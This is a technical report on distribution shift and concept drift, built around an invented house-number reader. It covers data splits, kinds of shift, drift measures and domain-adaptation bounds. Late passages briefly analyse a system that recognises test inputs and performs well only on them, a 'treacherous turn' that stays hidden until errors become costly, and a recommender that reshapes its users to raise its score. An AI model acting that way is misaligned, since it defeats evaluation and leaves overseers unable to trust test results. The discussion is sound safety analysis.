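# Abrupt shift and gradual drift: how changes in data affect a model trained on the past

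## What a trained model takes for granted about future data

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A program that sorts post, scores loan applications or forecasts rain learns its rules from past examples, and its makers usually fix those rules before release. The new examples it receives may differ from the old ones on the first day, because the program is now used in another country or for other customers, or they may diverge over years while the program stays the same. In both cases, the program can make more mistakes than its makers' tests led them to expect, even if the code has no faults.

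Most such programs are products of supervised learning. The raw material is a collection of pairs, each made up of an input and a label, which is the correct answer for that input. Training is an automatic search for settings of the model, its parameters, that bring its outputs into line with the labels. Take a system that reads house numbers from street photographs. The inputs are photographs of front doors, the labels are the numbers that human annotators typed in for each house, and training adjusts the parameters until the output for most photographs matches the typed number. (The system is imaginary, and every figure for it, here and later, is an invention for the sake of illustration.)

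High accuracy in training is weak evidence that a model will do well on new photographs, because a large enough model can simply memorise the training photographs. Engineers therefore keep back some of the labelled photographs, the test set, and count the finished model's errors on those. This gives an estimate of how often the model will be wrong across all the photographs it will meet, a rate no one can observe. The estimate relies on an assumption that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states in its account of generalisation: training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. A distribution, written P, specifies how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. Draws are independent if seeing one doesn't help someone who knows P guess the next. For a working system, the assumption must also hold for the photographs of next month and next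 year.

If these assumptions hold, a large enough test set gives a precise estimate of a model's error rate. With n test examples, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most √(0.25/n). *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that one standard deviation equals one percentage point with about 2,500 examples, and two standard deviations equal one percentage point with 10,000. A stricter inequality due to Hoeffding, valid for any finite n, requires about 15,000. The guarantee weakens if engineers repeatedly use the same test set and keep whichever model scores best, since the best score is then partly luck. Another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), quotes a 1973 warning about this.

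A more precise test score doesn't show whether future photographs will come from P. Suppose the house-number reader scores 98% on 10,000 test photographs. The standard deviation of that score is 0.14 percentage points, and a test set a hundred times larger would cut it to 0.014. If half the city's owners replace their plates next spring, the score will still be a precise estimate of the model's accuracy in the city as it was before the change. Nickel wrote in *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) that the train-test method is used to "infer, not measure" a model's error. Inferring the error on new cases from past ones requires an assumption about how the two are related.

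Nickel also argues that the premise can fail before any time has passed. Film ratings, for example, come from people who chose the films themselves or followed a website's suggestions, so they are an unrepresentative sample of all possible pairings of viewer and film. Nickel proves that, for data of this kind and without strong further assumptions, no test design gives a valid score for the vast majority of pairings. The proof depends on giving every possible pairing equal weight. A company that cares only about the pairings its own site will produce has an easier problem, but it must still assume that next year's pairings will resemble this year's.

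### Random splits and time splits

Engineers usually choose the test set by a random split, in which they shuffle all the labelled examples and set aside, say, a fifth. In a time split, they train only on examples from before a certain moment and test only on examples from after it. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, describes the training and test periods as overlapping completely under a random split and not at all under a time split.

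If the photographs span five years, a random split puts old and recent plates into the training and test sets in about the same proportions. Because this makes the two sets alike, the test score doesn't measure any difference between the collection and later data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits. The original samples came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. They write that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and it destroys the evidence of which patterns hold from one source to the next.

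The way data is split into training and test sets can change which model scores best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) used second-by-second records from a Canadian coast guard ship to predict how much fuel it burns. Under a random split, two methods built from decision trees reached an R² of 0.99 and 0.98 (1 is perfect prediction), against 0.71 to 0.80 for four linear models. When the models were trained on the earliest 80% of the records and tested on the last 20%, the linear models scored higher. Under the random split, nearly every test record was close in time to training records, so a flexible model could score well by filling in the gaps between them.

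That explanation has little to do with the ship or the sea having changed, so a gap between the two scores is not by itself a measure of distribution shift. The assumption that records are independent can also fail. In *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasting in Bangladesh, a model that received only the weather station and the date reached an AUC of 0.889 on a random split. (AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen wet day above a randomly chosen dry one.) No model in the study did as well on future years. The best of those that also received the previous week's rainfall reached 0.879. Rain tends to fall on many stations at once, so if the training data include other stations' records for the same day, the date alone is a strong clue to the weather.

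*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) comes closer than the others to separating the two effects. Its models predict how long a line of code survives before someone deletes it, and they are scored by concordance, roughly the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the data was split by file and 0.72 when the models were tested on later data. It was about 0.75 when the data was split by commit, the batch of changes in which a line arrived, with no separation in time. So about 0.08 of the 0.11 drop came from lines that were added together and survived for similar lengths of time, and about 0.03 came from everything else, including change over time.

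A model may also score lower on a forward test than on a random one because it often has fewer training examples, or because the later examples are harder. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) controls for the number of examples by using training sets of the same size in shuffled order. On currency-exchange data, where past prices give a model little to exploit, the random and forward scores agreed. *Wild-Time* (2022), a collection of data sets that each span a long period, tests for difficulty by keeping the later test data fixed and changing only the training data. On its satellite-image task, accuracy was about 54% after training on the earlier period alone and about 58% after training on data from all periods, so harder examples cannot fully explain the lower accuracy.

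Many researchers cannot run a time-split test because their data sets lack usable timestamps. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 data sets commonly used to compare methods on tabular data. They judged that 53 might contain changes over time, and found usable timestamps for only 15. On industrial data sets with dates, they compared random and time-based splits of equal size. The ranking of methods changed, and the lead of XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, shrank on several data sets. A team that relied on random splits could therefore pick the wrong model as well as overestimate its performance.

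For a system that will run on future data, a time-split test estimates performance better than a random split does, but it is still only an estimate. It shows how a model trained on data up to 2024 did in 2025, and relying on that result for 2027 assumes that the next change will resemble the last. A random split suits some other tasks, such as filling in missing entries in an old archive, where the test data should come from the same years as the training data. *bioLeak* (2026) states the general rule that an evaluation is meaningful only when the split matches the prediction task.

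### Covariate, label and concept shift

When the distribution in use differs from the one in training, it helps to know which part has moved. With x for the input and y for the label, a distribution over pairs breaks into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The joint probability of an input x and an answer y can be written as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y). P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how probable each answer is once the input is known. Likewise, P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x | y) is how probable each input is once the answer is known. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the usual kinds of shift as a change in one factor of a pair while the other stays fixed.

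In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, if a new typeface for house numbers becomes popular, the photographs look different, but the correct label for a plate that reads 42 is still 42. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, if a developer builds an estate of long streets with the same plates as everywhere else, numbers above 100 go from rare to common, but a photograph of number 142 looks the same as before.

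Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a model might predict a house's registered number from the plate on the house. If the council renumbers the street from the other end and the owners leave their old plates up, the correct answer for the plate "12" becomes 48. If the task were only to copy the digits on the plate, there would be no concept shift, because the correct answer would still be 12.

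The categories overlap more than their formulas suggest. If every photograph leaves no doubt about its label, the new estate doesn't change P(y | x), so the label shift is also a covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out this special case. But some real photographs are ambiguous, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for them by giving each input a probability for every label, with certainty as a special case. For example, a dirty plate might be either 17 or 77, with dirt equally likely to produce the same smear on both. If 17s are four times as common as 77s, the probability that the plate is a 17 is 0.8. Once the new estate makes the two numbers equally common, the probability is 0.5. The label shift has changed P(y | x), even though the meaning of the plates hasn't changed.

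*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" or "semantic shift" largely for the arrival of classes that were absent from training, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs. This report uses "concept shift" in the narrower sense, where the correct answer for the same input changes.

In that narrower sense, it is the hardest of the three to deal with. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same, but everything once called a cat is now called a dog and vice versa. Inspecting the pictures could not reveal the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) likewise concludes that no method for estimating how common each class is can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. The renumbered street is a small example, since a camera car would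 take the same photographs before and after the renumbering.

### Total variation distance and the house-number reader

To say how far apart two distributions are, one common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose that all plates in the training photographs are of the old style, that 30% of the plates in use are of a new style, and that the mix of photographs and answers among old-style plates stays the same. Then the calculation takes two lines:

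Old-style plate: |1.00 − 0.70| = 0.30  
New-style plate: |0.00 − 0.30| = 0.30

Any other event would include only part of one group or let the two partly cancel, so no event gives a larger gap and the distance is 0.30. The measure covers answers as well as photographs. If each photograph has only one possible answer and the council renumbers a tenth of the houses, the distance between the distributions of photographs and answers together is 0.10, while the distance between the distributions of photographs alone is zero.

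The probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. This includes the event that the model's output is wrong, so a model with a 2% error rate on the training distribution has an error rate of at most 32% on any distribution at a distance of 0.30. In the plate example above, a model that misread every new-style plate and still misread 2% of the old-style ones would come close to this limit, with an error rate of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 31.4%.

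The house-number reader does better than that. Let it be right on 98% of old-style plates and 70% of new-style plates, and let s be the share of new-style plates among the photographs it meets. Then

accuracy = 0.98 × (1 − s) + 0.70 × s = 0.98 − 0.28 × s

When s = 0, as in the training data and a random test set drawn from them, accuracy is 98%. It falls by 2.8 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in s, the share of new-style plates, reaching 89.6% at s = 0.30 and 70% at s = 1. Because the training photographs contain no new-style plates, s is also the total variation distance from the training distribution. At s = 0.30, accuracy falls by 8.4 points, well below the maximum loss of 30 points implied by the distance alone. The formula treats 98% and 70% as constants, which is correct as long as the model's parameters stay fixed after training and the plates within each style remain as easy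 or as hard to read as before.

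## Abrupt and gradual change defined, and cases that fit neither

By the accuracy formula, the house-number reader's accuracy today depends only on s, the current share of new-style plates, but how s reached that value affects what it will be next year. People often confuse two questions about this history, which are when the change first affects the model and how fast the world changed. The change can affect the model from its first day of use, if the data had already changed by then, or only later, during service.

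The term "concept shift" has more than one meaning. Some authors use it for abrupt change and keep "concept drift" for continuous change, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) point out in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, at one point use "concept shift" for a model that learns from one distribution and later receives data from another. The change between the two distributions could have been slow. Both uses differ from the narrower sense, in which the correct answer for the same input changes.

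If the two questions are kept apart, there are four cases:

| | The difference arises at once | The difference builds up slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets it on the first day of use | The makers train the reader on one town and sell it to another | The makers train the reader on ten-year-old photographs of a town whose owners have been replacing plates ever since |
| The model meets it during service | The council orders a new plate for every house | Householders replace their plates one by one |

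Both cases in the upper row are deployment shift. In the first, neither town needs to have changed, because the difference is between two places. In the second, the town changed slowly, but the model was trained on plates from ten years ago and then used on today's, with none from the years between, so it encounters the whole change at once.

Suppose that 30% of the plates in the other town are new-style, and that the share in the first town has risen by three percentage points a year for ten years. Then s is 0.30 on the first day in both cases. If the towns are otherwise alike, no test on that day's photographs can distinguish the two cases. A year later, s may still be 0.30 in the other town, but it will be 0.33 in the first if the rise continues at the same pace. One batch of fresh training photographs could solve the problem for good in the other town, but in the first the batch would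 start to go out of date immediately. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that changes with different causes can look the same in the distribution and still call for different responses.

In the lower row, the test score was right on the day of release and became wrong later. The council's order is an abrupt change if the contractors work quickly, and the householders' replacements are gradual drift. A single system can face several of these cases at once, for example if its makers sell it to a new town where owners are also replacing their plates.

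### Magnitude, duration, path length and rate

"Quickly" and "slowly" need definitions. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, proposed four measures of change. All of them start from a distance D(t, u) between the distribution at time t and the distribution at a later time u:

Magnitude = D(t, u)  
Duration = u − t  
Path length = the sum of the distances over n equal steps from t to u, as n grows without limit  
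Rate at time t = n · D(t − 0.5/n, t + 0.5/n), as n grows without limit

Magnitude is the distance between the start and the end only, while path length adds up all the movement in between. Rate is the speed of change at one moment, and the average rate is path length divided by duration. D can be any sensible distance. Webb and colleagues used Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1, in their experiments. Two of them switched to total variation distance in a later paper, *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017), because it is simpler to analyse and faster to compute.

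If s for the plates rises steadily from 0 to 0.30 over ten years, the magnitude and path length, measured by total variation distance, are both 0.30, and the rate is 0.03 a year. If the new style instead goes out of fashion, so that s rises to 0.30 in six years and falls to 0.10 by the tenth, the magnitude over the ten years is only 0.10, but the path length is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Someone who compared only the first and last years would conclude that little had happened, although nearly a third of the plates were unfamiliar to the reader around the sixth year.

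If every plate in town changed at the same instant, the distance across that instant would be 1 however short the interval, so the rate would be infinite at that moment and zero before and after it. Averaged over the year, the rate would be 1 a year, and over a decade it would be 0.1 a year. An average rate therefore means little without the period it covers.

To test whether the magnitude of a change matters, Webb and colleagues generated 100 artificial data streams of 300,000 examples each, with one abrupt change after the first 100,000. They ran 13 methods that keep learning as examples arrive. When the correct answers changed and the inputs did not, larger changes caused larger immediate jumps in error for every method. The effect on recovery time differed between methods. Two took longer to recover from larger changes, and four took the same time regardless of size. Among the other seven,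 one recovered much faster from a change of magnitude 1.0 than from one of 0.5 or 0.75. Webb and colleagues call these results preliminary because they cover one kind of artificial data. The results do show that knowing only that a change is abrupt does little to predict how long a method will need to recover.

Magnitude is hard to measure on real data. The 2017 paper proves that total variation distance never shrinks as attributes are added to the comparison. With many attributes, small differences add up and the distance is likely to be close to 1, whether or not anything important has changed. Photographs have thousands of pixels, so a distance between whole photographs would be of little use. It would be better to measure the change in a few chosen features, such as the style of plate, although this would miss changes in anything else.

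### Types of drift

Webb and colleagues also turned the common names for types of drift into formulas. They picture the history of the data as a series of stable periods with transitions between them. A stable period is a stretch of at least some minimum length, φ, in which the distribution doesn't change at all. With E for the end of one stable period and S for the start of the next, their main types are as follows:

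| Type | Condition | House-number case |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | S − E ≤ δ | Contractors replace every plate within a week, and δ is a month |
| Extended | S − E > δ | Owners replace their plates over ten years |
| Gradual | D(t, t + ν) ≤ μ throughout the transition | No month moves the share of new plates by more than one percentage point |
| Incremental | From E to S, the distance from the old distribution never falls and the distance to the new one never rises | The share of new plates never drops back |
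| Probabilistic | P_t = (1 − f) · P_E + f · P_S, with f rising from 0 to 1 | Every plate is either old-style or new-style, and the new ones become more common |
| Blip | A new distribution lasts only a very short time | Halloween decorations hide half the plates for one evening |
| Recurring | The distribution of an earlier stable period returns | Snow covers many plates every winter |

Every transition is either abrupt or extended, but the other types can overlap. "Extended" describes how long the whole transition takes, and "gradual" describes the size of its steps. If owners replace plates over ten years but one estate of 2,000 houses switches on a single day, the drift is extended and may not be gradual. Webb and colleagues' formula for blip drift limits S − E, the length of the transition, as the formula for abrupt drift does. But their description of blip drift, and their example of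 an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday, concern how long the new distribution lasts. The table follows the description.

Replacing plates is probabilistic drift, because the town's photographs are a mixture of those showing old plates and those showing new ones, and only the proportions change. If the transition ends with new plates on every house, f in the formula is the share of new plates. This share never falls, so the drift is also incremental.

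Incremental drift can produce intermediate data rather than a mixture of old and new. Suppose the town's digits are all painted in one typeface, and their strokes slowly thin as the paint weathers. Stroke width is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and its mean falls from 20 mm to 12 mm. Halfway through, the mean is 16 mm and about 38% of houses have strokes between 15 and 17 mm wide. If owners were instead replacing 20 mm digits with 12 mm ones, with the same spread around each mean, only about 6% of houses would be in that range at the halfway point, because most would have strokes close to the old or new width. With wear, the model is given many digits of intermediate width, which are rare at both the start and the end.

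The two kinds of change also differ in path length. Webb and colleagues state that path length equals magnitude when the drift is monotone, meaning that it never turns back. Under total variation distance, the two are equal for the plates but not for the fading paint, where the distance between the first and last distributions of stroke width is about 0.95 and the path length is about 1.60. The path length can exceed 1, the maximum distance between two distributions, because it is the sum of many small distances.

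Other authors use the names differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "gradual" for a transition in which two distributions coexist and the new one supplies more and more of the examples, and "incremental" for continuous change in a single distribution. Webb and colleagues call the first kind probabilistic. Hinder and colleagues and Souza and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) adds that neither kind has to be smooth or always move in one direction, whereas Webb and colleagues allow no backward steps in incremental drift. The definition of gradual drift used for the house-number reader covers both the plates and the paint, since each changes in small steps over a long time.

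### Stable periods and the choice of time unit

Webb and colleagues based their definitions on stable periods to distinguish a series of small abrupt changes from an extended drift. If small abrupt changes could follow one another without a pause, a long series of them would have the same form as a drift, and no one could tell from the data whether there had been a thousand abrupt changes or one slow one. Requiring a stable period before and after each change removes the ambiguity by giving each transition a definite beginning and end.

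The requirement can be applied only after someone has chosen φ, the minimum length of a stable period. Suppose the town has 20,000 houses and owners replace 6,000 plates in ten years, or about 50 a month. Each replacement takes a few minutes and moves the distribution by 1/20,000, if the camera photographs every house equally often. If φ and δ are both one hour, the record contains thousands of stable periods separated by tiny abrupt changes, because many hours pass with no replacement anywhere in town. If φ is a month, the same ten years contain no stable period, because no month passes without a replacement, and the whole decade is a single extended drift.

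The council's order has the same problem. If contractors need six weeks to replace every plate, the change is extended when δ is a week and abrupt when δ is three months. In the 2026 framework for drift detection, whether a drift is abrupt doesn't depend on a choice of δ. A drift is abrupt only if its width, the time from its first to its last moment, is zero. By that definition, even a replacement completed in one night would not be abrupt if someone recorded the data by the minute.

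A change can also happen at different speeds on different scales. According to *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), which covers changes in how organisations carry out their work, each step within an incremental drift can be sudden or gradual. Methods that use a fixed-length window have trouble with such drifts because one window cannot suit both scales.

Some transitions have no first or last day at all. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes the share of the new distribution by an S-shaped curve:

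s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(t − t₀)/w))

Here t₀ is the midpoint and w is the nominal duration of the change. With a w of ten years, the share is about 12% five years before the midpoint and 88% five years after it, so nearly a quarter of the change falls outside its nominal duration. The curve never reaches 0 or 1, so strictly it has no stable periods, and the definitions that depend on E and S don't apply until someone decides how small a change to ignore.

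Webb and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that their thresholds make the types "inherently subjective" and recommend reporting magnitude, duration, rate and path length instead. They also question whether many real data streams consist of stable periods separated by changes. But Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, object that these measures also depend on choices, because no one observes a distribution directly. An engineer has to estimate it from a window, a set of examples collected over some period, and the estimate depends on where the window begins and ends.

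In one example, a quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. The averages of the first and second halves of the record differ by only about 5, because each half mixes its own earlier and later values. A short window at either end estimates the distribution there well, but if the other window covers the rest of the record, that longer window gives a poor estimate of the distribution at the opposite end.

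Windows can also make an abrupt change look slow. Suppose contractors replace every plate in one night, and an analyst compares the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it. The measured distance starts to rise 30 days before the replacement. Ten days before the replacement, the later window already contains 20 days of new plates, so the distance is 0.67. It reaches 1 on the night of the replacement and falls back to 0 over the next 30 days, so the one-night change appears to last two months.

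The 2017 paper found that the amount of change measured in real airline flight records depended strongly on the time unit. The mix of flights changed considerably from Friday to Saturday and again from Saturday to Sunday, but much less between successive weekdays. The first two whole weeks were almost the same, so a weekly comparison alone would have missed these daily changes. After those two weeks, the difference between weeks rose sharply. The daily changes were mainly in time of day and flight number, and the weekly changes were mainly in airports and flight length.

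How often data is collected can also determine whether it shows drift, even when the source and period are the same. A camera car that visits every July never photographs snow on the plates, while one that visits every month photographs it each winter. Hinder and colleagues point out this problem and, to make drift a property of the source, include in the definition of drift how likely an observation is at each time. Under this definition, there is no drift if knowing the time of an observation gives no information about its contents.

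Gaps in the record can make slow change look abrupt. Souza and colleagues describe a trap with sensors that record how mosquitoes fly. One species doesn't fly between dawn and dusk, while temperature and other conditions change. Without timestamps, the last insect of the morning and the first of the evening are next to each other in the record, so the way the insects fly seems to change suddenly. An analyst who has the timestamps can see that hours are missing. A camera car that returns every three years creates the same effect for plates, as does the reader trained on ten-year-old photographs.

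No choice of δ is correct for every purpose, but a practical choice is the time the operators need to respond. Whether a change counts as abrupt then depends on the operators as well as on the change itself. If they can label new photographs and retrain the reader only once a year, six weeks of plate replacement will be over before they can do anything, so it makes sense to call the change abrupt. If they retrain every night, they can follow the contractors street by street, and the same replacement is an extended drift.

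### Separate concerns in automated driving

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine problems that could make an automated car's camera software unsafe. The first two differ in when the model meets a change. The first is that the development data may poorly represent the real world, for example because some conditions are too rare in it or because the cameras on different versions of a car sit at different angles. The second is distributional shift over time. Even a "perfect" algorithm would later face new inputs, such as new models of car that look different from older ones.

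Engineers need to work on the two problems at different times. Willers and colleagues propose that, before release, engineers specify the weather, roads and objects the car will encounter, and then check how often each occurs in the data. Engineers can also plan for some later changes at this stage, such as ageing sensors. Measures against shift over time have to remain effective for as long as the product is in use.

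*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to fourteen problems and sorted them by source. It places shift over time among problems of the open world, along with gaps in coverage, where the data misses part of what is on the roads. It places "domain mismatch" under data preparation, and this includes differences between cameras, artificial images that don't resemble real ones, and training data that lacks some regions. The sorting is partly meant to help companies assign each problem to the right team. It is based on the judgement of safety specialists, and the paper doesn't measure how often each problem causes errors.

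This classification does not depend on how fast the change happens. Abrecht and colleagues put the seasons, ageing sensors, and changes in fashion and technology under the same heading, although these take very different lengths of time. One of their examples of a changing world is the electric scooter, which the makers of many data sets did not foresee. A detector trained on such data would generally label the rider as a pedestrian.

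The scooter example also shows why the date of release matters. If scooters appear after a car goes on sale, engineers have to find the problem by monitoring cars on the road. If scooters appear after the engineers have collected their data but before the sale, they could find the problem earlier by running a final test on recent street scenes. The world has changed in both cases, but in the second the change affects the model from its first day of use, as it does for the reader with ten-year-old photographs. A team responsible only for the quality of the original data could miss this problem, and so could a team that starts work after release. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in cars without any fault, requires monitoring during operation. This covers the second team's work, but it would reveal the scooter problem only once the car was on the road.

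### Change that responds to the model

Sometimes the model itself causes the change, whereas in all the cases so far the world would have changed in the same way without it. Suppose a delivery firm uses the house-number reader, and owners whose plates it misreads keep losing parcels. Some of them put up plainer plates, and s falls. A reader that misread different plates would lead other owners to replace theirs. The town's distribution that year would therefore depend on which reader the firm had installed.

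*Performative Prediction* (2020) named this effect. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For instance, traffic forecasts alter traffic, and predictions of where crime will occur alter where the police go, which may deter crime. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, describes the effect with a map from a model's parameters, θ, to the distribution that appears after the model is released. In the notation used for the plates, P_t becomes P(θ), so the distribution depends on the model as well as, or instead of, the date.

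The usual response to the resulting shift is to retrain the model on the new data. But the retrained model has different parameters, which can change the distribution again. *Performative Prediction* therefore looks for an equilibrium, a model that is optimal for the distribution it produces. A time-split test cannot show whether a new model has this property, because people produced even recent test data while responding to the old model.

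Some of the people who respond want the model to fail. Suppose the council uses the plate reader to find owners who haven't paid a local charge, and some of them experiment with plates until they find one that it misreads. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) lists three features that distinguish this kind of change from ordinary drift. It affects only the examples from people with something to hide; it depends on the model in use, because those people learn about the model before trying to evade it; and their aim is always to cause errors. They may also be able to manipulate procedures for detecting drift, most of which assume that drift is unrelated to the model.

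Total variation distance limits how much accuracy the plate reader can lose. Owners who choose plates to defeat the plate reader can bring the loss much closer to that limit than ordinary owners do, because they have no reason to choose a new plate that it reads correctly.

The change can also raise the model's score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a system that recommends content and scores well if it predicts what users will click. It can improve its score by learning to predict its present users better, or by changing which users it has or what they prefer. The designers want only the first. The paper calls the incentive for the second "hidden" if the system behaves as though it were absent, and warns that a change in the training method can make the system act on it. Rising accuracy could then be a sign of harmful shift, whereas shift lowers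 the accuracy of the house-number reader.

None of these cases has a fixed place among the four in the first table. The model's release sets off the change, so data from before the release cannot contain it. The change can then be fast, if owners who want to avoid the charge share a successful plate with their neighbours, or slow, if people gradually get used to a recommendation system. Its duration and rate can still be measured, but those measurements don't show that replacing the model would alter the course of the change.

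Another difficulty arises if a system can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises test inputs without error from some detail, such as the file format, and gives good answers only on those inputs. The detail then appears with probability 1 in testing and 0 in use, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. The upper limit on the error rate in use becomes 100%, which is uninformative. Yet the inputs could match in everything the engineers thought to compare, and the system could pass both a random-split test and a time-split test.

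A theory of learning that doesn't assume examples are independent draws from one distribution may not solve this. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer could run in full, already does without that assumption. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its total prediction error has a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the true source of the data.

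A limit on total error doesn't restrict when errors occur or how much harm each one does. In training, a wrong answer usually has no consequences outside the computer, while in use it may have serious ones. A harmful hypothesis could make the same predictions as a harmless one while errors have no consequences, then differ when a single wrong answer does great damage. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. Distribution shift in the strict sense doesn't arise here, because the theory never assumed a fixed distribution, but training and use still differ. Such a failure is therefore compatible with good guarantees on error, though the argument doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce a system that behaves this way.

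## How the error of an unchanged model grows under each kind of change

An unchanged model, whose parameters stay fixed after training, gives the same output for a photograph in its tenth year as on its first day. The set of cases it gets wrong is therefore fixed too. Call this set A. It contains every pair of a photograph and a correct answer for which the model's output differs from the answer. The model's error rate at time t is the probability of meeting such a pair:

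error at time t = P_t(A)

Since model A stays the same, its error rate can change only if the distribution does. The error rate at time t depends only on the distribution at that time, not on how the distribution changed before then.

A limit on the change follows at once. Making a mistake is an event, namely A, so its probability can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions:

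|P_t(A) − P_0(A)| ≤ TV(P_0, P_t)

The inequality holds for covariate, label and concept shift. It limits how far the error rate can fall as well as how far it can rise. It applies only if the model stays the same, because retraining would replace A with a different set, and the two error rates would no longer be probabilities of the same event.

The speed of the change doesn't appear in the inequality, but it determines how much time is left to react. Suppose the operators of the house-number reader want to step in before accuracy drops below 95%. By the accuracy formula, accuracy falls to that level when s, the share of new-style plates, reaches 0.107. The operators have about three years and seven months if s rises by three percentage points a year, but four and a half days if contractors replace every plate at an even pace over six weeks.

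### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

To use the inequality, an engineer would need labels for the new photographs, because it depends on the distance between two joint distributions of photographs and answers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, wanted a bound that engineers could estimate mostly from unlabelled data. They call the setting of the training data the source and the setting of use the target, and they allow only two possible answers. For this bound, we can therefore suppose that the model only reports whether a house number is odd or even, with the same error rates as before, 2% on old-style plates and 30% on new-style ones.

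Their first theorem separates a change in the inputs from a change in the answers:

target error ≤ source error + d₁ + labelling difference

Here d₁ is twice the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs. The labelling difference is the average gap between the correct answers for the same input in the two settings. When 30% of plates are new-style and the answers haven't changed, the bound is 2% + 60% = 62%, while the reader's true error rate is 10.4%. The factor of two isn't needed, because the chance of error on any input lies between 0 and 1. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) uses a single total variation distance, which would lower the bound to 32%.

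Ben-David and colleagues had two objections to d₁. No one can estimate it accurately from a finite sample if the distributions are arbitrary. It also takes the largest difference over all events, including many that no model of the kind in use could turn into a mistake, and so it "unnecessarily inflates the bound". Their main theorem replaces it with a narrower distance. Leaving sampling error aside for the moment,

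target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH + λ

H is the set of models that the training method could have produced. Any two models in H disagree about some share of the source photographs and some share of the target photographs. The term ½ d_HΔH is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of models in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves, so it is small if one model could do well in both settings.

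The proof compares the reader with h*, the model that achieves λ. On target photographs, the reader can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate on the source plus ½ d_HΔH. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The reader's target error is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d_HΔH plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

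Estimating the distance term requires no labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that estimating it from samples essentially means training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier in the chosen set can't separate them, the distance is small. For a simpler relative of d_HΔH, Ben-David and colleagues prove that the distance is exactly 2 × (1 − the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the two samples). At s = 0.30, a classifier that assigns every new-style plate to the target and everything else to the source makes no mistakes on the source and misclassifies 70% of the target, so the distance is 0.60 and half of it is 0.30.

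If some model could read both styles with 2% error on each, λ would be at most 4% and the bound at most 2% + 30% + 4% = 36%. This is slightly worse than the 32% from the plain inequality, but estimating the 30% requires only unlabeled photographs.

Concept shift affects only λ. If the council renumbers a tenth of the houses so that odd becomes even, and the old plates stay up, the photographs don't change and the distance term is zero. But every model must be wrong about those houses either before or after the renumbering, so λ is at least 10%. Ben-David and colleagues admit that estimating λ takes labelled target data, and that anyone with enough of it wouldn't need to adapt a model from the source.

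### Why the bounds are often loose

The plain inequality is loose for the plates because it uses no information about the model. It covers the worst case, in which every replaced plate turns a right answer into a wrong one, but the model still reads most new-style plates correctly.

The main theorem has a different weakness, which is the price of estimating its distance term from samples. With m unlabelled photographs from each setting, the full version adds

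4 √((2d · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of examples that models in H can label in every possible way. For a linear model with 1,600 input features, d is 1,601. If δ is 5% and m is 10,000, the added term is about 7.1, although no error rate can exceed 1. With a million photographs from each setting it is still 0.86. Neural networks usually have far larger VC dimensions.

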